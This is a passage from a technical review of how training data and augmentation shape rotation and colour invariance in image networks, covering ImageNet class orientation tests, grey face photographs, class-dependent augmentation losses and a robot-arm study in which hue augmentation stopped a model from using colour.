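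Idrissi and colleagues also tested existing models against the annotations. Annotators marked pose, background, pattern and colour most often, and the models handled all four well. The models did worse when an image differed in texture or shape, or when something blocked the object. The variety explanation predicts this result, but label errors may also contribute, because the models did worst on the factors where ImageNet's own labels were least reliable.

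### A measure of orientation for each class

Hölzl and colleagues' two-sample test, which uses a classifier to distinguish untouched images from randomly turned ones, could provide the missing measure for quarter turns. The classifier's accuracy ranges from 50%, for images with no usual orientation, to 87.5%. They ran the test on whole datasets, but it could also work on a single class.

Suppose the classifier can always see which way up an object is, and let q₁ to q₄ be the shares of a class's photographs at the four orientations. The turned images are spread evenly over all four, so the best possible accuracy is

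½ + ¼ Σₖ |qₖ − ¼|

For example:

| Photographs in the class | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| All upright | 87.5% |
| Half upright, half upside down | 75% |
| 70% upright, 10% at each other orientation | 72.5% |
| 25% at each orientation | 50% |

A tester would calculate the score for every class from the training images before testing any network on turned copies. If the variety explanation is right, accuracy should drop a lot for classes near 87.5% and only a little for classes near 50%. Round objects such as oranges would also score near 50%, so the tester should use the outline test from the previous section to identify them.

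An ImageNet class has about 1,000 training images. If the tester sets aside 200 of them to measure the classifier's accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. That is precise enough to distinguish beetles from buses, but not the two middle rows of the table. More seriously, the remaining 800 images may be too few for the classifier to learn what an upright bus looks like, in which case buses would wrongly score near 50%. Training one classifier on all the classes and scoring it on each separately would help, although it might miss an orientation that is usual in only one class.

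A similar test for colour would replace the rotations with random hue shifts. It would have to use objects cut out from their backgrounds, because a purple lawn, for example, would reveal the shift whatever the object's colour.

The orientation score did not predict where built-in equivariance would help most. Hölzl and colleagues found that their equivariant network gained 27.87 points over the standard one on aircraft, which had the strongest usual orientation, and only 1.85 points on images of tissue, which had the weakest. One might expect the opposite, since equivariance seems best suited to images with no usual orientation. Across nine datasets, the gain depended mainly on how few training images there were. So even a plausible link between the score and accuracy drops would need testing.

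### Grey photographs of faces

*What's color got to do with it?* (Bhatta, Mery and colleagues, 2023) tested one specific version of the training-image explanation on face recognition networks, which score how alike the faces in two photographs are. It found that the networks were almost insensitive to colour. The scores for colour pairs and for grey copies of the same pairs had a correlation of about 0.97, even though the network had trained on colour photographs.

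However, that collection included some grey images. In three popular training sets, about 6% to 8% of the images were grey. Training treats each person as a class, and between 34% and 60% of people had at least one grey photograph. A network might learn to ignore colour in order to give a person's grey and colour photographs the same label.

The researchers tested this by removing all the grey images from one training set, which left 3.9 million. They trained networks on either these colour images or grey copies of them, then compared the networks' accuracy on benchmarks that consist mostly of colour photographs. ResNet-101 was not significantly more accurate when trained in colour, so the researchers conclude that the stray grey photographs in the original set don't explain the invariance to colour.

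Like the earlier results from grey-trained networks, this shows only that a deep network can work without colour. To test whether a network trained only on colour photographs ignores colour, one would compare its scores on colour pairs with its scores on grey copies of those pairs.

Colour variation within a class may still explain colour invariance, even if no training image is grey. Bhatta and colleagues found that skin colour varied a great deal between photographs of the same person. Colour is then a poor guide to identity, so training should favour ignoring it. When they limited the first layer to a single filter, the networks learned one that converts the image to grey.

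The training images can't be the whole explanation, though. The shallower ResNet-18 was significantly less accurate when trained on grey versions of the same photographs, which means it did benefit from colour. The researchers suggest that shallow networks can't learn such complex features, so they depend more on simple ones like colour.

### Adding altered copies

If variety in the training images makes a network invariant, adding grey or rotated copies should help the classes that lack invariance. Alsallakh and colleagues proposed adding grey copies. Augmentation makes predictions more stable, as the ConvNeXt results showed, but it can also lower accuracy, more for some classes than others.

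Balestriero and colleagues reported in 2022 that even common augmentations such as cropping and colour changes can favour some ImageNet classes over others, according to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023). Bouchacourt and colleagues had seen the same effect with cropping, which raised ResNet-18's overall accuracy from 63.49% to 70.05% but lowered it for about 12% of classes. Accuracy fell by 22 points for cassette players and 21 points for maillots (a type of swimsuit). The researchers found no clear pattern in the affected classes.

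*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports accuracy losses of up to 20% for individual classes and traces them to overlap between classes. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for cassette players and tape players, so augmentation could lower accuracy on one by making the network predict the other more often, as with the duplicate classes discussed earlier. A curator who adds grey copies should therefore check which classes the newly misclassified images are assigned to before concluding that the network needed colour to recognise them.

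*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures the effect by how much augmentation widens the gap between the highest and lowest class accuracies. If the gap is 40 points without augmentation and 50 points with it, the effect is 10 points. The paper reports that its training method reduces such increases. However, the gap depends on only two classes, so it can stay the same while many classes in between lose accuracy.

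Augmentation can also affect properties that it wasn't meant to change. Idrissi and colleagues found that random colour changes made models more robust to differences in colour and brightness, but less robust to differences in pose.

For quarter turns, the average loss of 7.71 points in the networks that Hölzl and colleagues trained from scratch hides wide differences between the nine datasets:

| Images | Loss from adding quarter turns (points) |
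|---|---|
| Household and office objects | 14.86 |
| Aircraft | 13.10 |
| General objects (Caltech-256) | 12.07 |
| Scenes | 10.74 |
| Pets | 9.10 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 7.28 |
| Materials | 1.03 |
| Tissue | 0.71 |
| Food | 0.51 |

These accuracies were measured on upright images, so they exclude any gain on rotated ones. The losses were smallest for materials, tissue and food, which often have no obvious right way up. This fits the idea that rotated copies reduce accuracy when orientation is a useful clue. But these are also the three largest datasets, and a network with plenty of images may have less trouble learning four orientations at once.

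Deng and colleagues found that training on more data seemed to improve invariance to rotation and loss of colour more than augmentation with altered copies did. They suggest this is because large collections contain more natural variation. But larger collections also make networks more accurate and possibly more confident, which raises effective invariance by itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the variation was responsible.

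### When a task needs colour

Adding altered copies of images assumes that their labels remain correct. The label "strawberry" is still correct when the image is turned grey, but "red ball" is wrong once the ball's hue has shifted to blue. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, the robot-control study from July 2026, shows what can happen when augmentation violates this assumption.

The researchers trained one version of a model called SmolVLA on images with random changes, including hue shifts of up to 180 degrees in either direction. On one set of simulated tasks, this version did as well in grey (90.5%) as in colour (89.8%). The version trained without these changes fell from 89.4% in colour to 10.0% in grey.

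They then gave a real robot arm a red ball and a blue ball of the same shape and told it which one to pick up. The model without augmentation succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials, and the augmented model in 48.8%. A robot that grasped perfectly but chose a ball at random would succeed about half the time. The augmented model took the wrong ball in 37 of its 41 failures, and the other model in 2 of its 17. The augmented model's excellent score on grey images therefore reflected a defect, since it had largely stopped using colour.

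A third version kept the hue fixed during training but varied the saturation from zero to four times the original. It succeeded in 95.0% of the trials with the two balls and never took the wrong one. So training on some faded images doesn't have to stop a model from using colour, which is encouraging for the proposal to add grey copies. But few of the randomly chosen saturations would have been close to zero, so a training set with many fully grey copies could have a different effect. The grey-scale test compared only the other two versions, so it doesn't show how well this one performs without colour.

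A second model, π0.5, gave less clear results. It succeeded in 47.5% of trials without augmentation and 40.0% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even without augmentation, it failed mostly by taking the wrong ball, which the researchers attribute to its earlier training.

SmolVLA's image encoder kept its original weights in every version, so all versions computed the same features from a given image. They must have differed in how the later parts of the model, which choose the robot's movements, used colour. Measuring the encoder's features would therefore not have distinguished the version that failed without colour from the version that ignored it.
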